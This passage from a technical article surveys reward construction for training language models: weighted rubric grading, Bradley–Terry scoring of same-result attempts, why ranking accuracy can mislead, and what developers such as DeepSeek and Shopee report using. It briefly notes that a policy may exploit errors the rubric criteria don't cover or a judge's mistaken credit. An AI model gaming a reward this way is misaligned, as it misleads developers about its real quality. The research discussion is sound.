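- shows that the multiples of 15 need subtracting once (weight 5)
- states a conclusion (weight 1)
- asserts a step without justifying it (weight −3)

A meets the first three criteria and earns 8/8, or 1. B earns 3/8, or 0.375. An answer that only states that the result is obviously 46 earns (1 − 3)/8, or −0.25, although a grader that checked only the final number would give it full marks.

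The score has a fixed meaning, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, and the weights keep good layout from making up for a missing step. Judging one criterion is also easier than judging the whole answer. But the judge is still a learned model, and if it wrongly credits B with the subtraction, B's reward rises from 0.375 to 1. Someone also has to write criteria that cover the ways an answer can go wrong, and a policy may find an error they don't cover.

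### Bradley–Terry scores among attempts with the same test result

Fixed checks also have a weakness that shows up especially on hard problems. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from those attempts. This wastes a lot of computation with software agents, because each attempt can involve dozens of commands.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use a learned judgment only to separate attempts that the tests can't separate:

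1. The policy makes several attempts at a task, and the project's tests pass or fail each one.
2. The policy then acts as judge. It compares pairs of attempts with the same test result and says which is better and whether the preference is slight, clear or strong. For failed attempts, the question is which made more progress toward a fix.
3. A Bradley–Terry model, weighted by these strengths, turns the comparisons into one score per attempt.
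4. The method standardizes the scores, sets those near the average to zero, and scales the rest to between −1 and 1. Call the result q.
5. A failed attempt earns a_0·q and a successful one earns 1 + a_1·q.

The constants a_0 and a_1 add up to less than 1, so the worst successful attempt always gets a higher reward than the best failed one. In the main experiments, a_0 was 0.15 and a_1 was 0, so the comparisons affected only the rewards for failed attempts.

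This use of the formula is closer to Bradley and Terry's original one, with a few competitors that each have their own score. Unlike an ordinary reward model, the judge also has the known correct patch to help it.

Suppose all four attempts at a task fail and their standardized scores are 1.2, 0.3, −0.3 and −1.2. The middle two count as zero, so the rewards are 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. Under GRPO the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, because dividing by the standard deviation turns small rewards into full-sized updates. The limit on a_0 therefore keeps passes ranked above failures but doesn't keep the judge's influence small. The paper also describes an alternative that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would give the best attempt an advantage of only 0.2.

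On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a policy with 14 billion parameters solved 34.7% when trained with the added comparisons and 32.1% when trained with the tests alone. A policy with 32 billion parameters solved 35.5% and 34.4%, respectively. Random rewards of the same size didn't reproduce the gains, which suggests that the comparisons carried information. The gains were consistent but small. The reported spread of about 1 point comes from repeated evaluations of the same trained policy, so it doesn't include variation between training runs.

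Fan and colleagues' agent is further evidence that a learned score can help where a final check gives little information. Besides the small gain on GAIA, adding their reward model's score to the check raised accuracy from 32% to 41% on xbench and from 43.5% to 45.3% on WebWalkerQA, two other information-search tests. They trained the reward model on attempts at the same kinds of task the agent faced, which may be why their result differs from the one in *Tülu 3*.

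### Does better ranking mean better training?

Developers usually choose a reward model by how accurately it ranks pairs of responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that this accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the reward model trains a policy. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a policy writes, training is slow, even if it ranks those outputs perfectly.

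A policy with only two answers shows why. Suppose it writes A with probability p = σ(θ) and B otherwise, and training adjusts θ. The average reward then rises with θ at the rate

p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B).

If a policy chooses answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)². Scores of 0.51 for A and 0.50 for B rank the two correctly, but the policy learns 100 times more slowly than with scores of 1 and 0. The variance and the learning speed both shrink as p approaches 0 or 1, so a reward model that works well for one policy may be nearly useless for another. A benchmark that measures only ranking accuracy therefore cannot identify the best reward model for every policy.

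GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which would cancel a uniform shrinking, so the example exaggerates the problem for developers who use GRPO. The division can't help when the scores are identical. For example, if the policy never solves a problem, a fixed check correctly marks every attempt wrong, and the policy learns nothing from them.

There is a second reason why selection and training can come apart. *SWE-RM* (2025), on reward models for software agents, reports that verifiers which selected about equally well produced different results in reinforcement learning. This is easy to reproduce on paper. Suppose only the first of four attempts is right, and two verifiers score them as follows:

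| | Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Wrong attempt | Wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verifier's scores | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GRPO advantages | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Second verifier's scores | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| GRPO advantages | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −1.72 |

Both verifiers rank the right attempt above every wrong one, so best-of-N selection, which uses only the top of the ranking, picks it with either verifier. Reinforcement learning uses every score and the distances between them, so training on the second verifier's scores makes two wrong attempts more likely.

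Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found a similar gap between generative and scalar reward models. They trained one of each from the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same preference data. The generative model ranked answers much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of that advantage disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning.

They blame the way developers turn a written verdict into a number. The usual reward is the probability the judge gives to the letter of the preferred answer. Once the judge has written out its reasoning, this probability tends to be extreme, so it no longer distinguishes a narrow win from a clear one. Their method, ranking-based reward construction, uses only the verdicts. The judge compares the policy's answers with one another, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats. Repeated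 votes reduce random errors, and overruling the least supported verdicts removes cycles. To save computation, the judge can instead compare each answer with a few fixed reference answers.

Compared with using probabilities, this raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 35.8% to 41.3% and accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a set of knowledge questions, from 52.9% to 57.3%. The result supports the view that the weakness was in the conversion, not the judge.

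For a problem with a known answer, however, counting wins ignores whether each answer is correct. If the policy writes A, B, C and the guess of 30, the judge may rank them A, C, B and 30, with rewards proportional to 3, 2, 1 and 0. A and C are equally right but receive different rewards. If all four answers were wrong, the best of them would still receive the highest reward. Rankings suit tasks where answers differ by degree. For mathematics, they make more sense among answers with the same test result, as in the work on software agents.

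### What developers say they use

Most published training recipes check mathematics and code with programs and use learned judgments for the rest. *Tülu 3* first trained its policies on preference pairs with DPO, then used fixed checks. *DeepSeek-R1* used fixed checks for reasoning, a pairwise reward model for helpfulness, and, for safety, a classifier that judged each answer separately. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade project trained a large Bradley–Terry model on human preferences in 2025, so the method is still used for that purpose.

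*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), a report by the online retailer Shopee, describes training a reasoning model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Shopee based the rewards mainly on pass rates from running code and checking instructions, with penalties for excessive length and repetition. Where it needed a learned reward, it used a generative model, because its developers found that Bradley–Terry scores caused what they call advantage flipping.

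A small reward error can reverse the training signal for an attempt that scores near its group's average. Suppose four attempts score 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. The average is 0.95, so training makes the second attempt more likely. If the reward model underrates that attempt by 0.1, its score of 0.9 falls below the new average of 0.925, and training makes it less likely. Shopee's generative model compares each attempt with a reference answer and rates it better, similar or worse, so these small differences disappear.

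Any noisy score would have the same problem, whatever loss produced it, so this isn't strong evidence against the Bradley–Terry loss in particular. According to the report, the generative model was more accurate than scalar alternatives, but the comparison changed both the reasoning and the form of the verdict at once.

These accounts date from 2024 and 2025 and come from developers who publish their methods, so they don't show what the leading laboratories use for their 2026 models, especially for research and long agent tasks, where fixed checks are scarcest. But DeepSeek, Shopee and the Allen Institute all had preference data and could train a reward model on it, and none of them made a Bradley–Terry score the main reward for mathematics or code.
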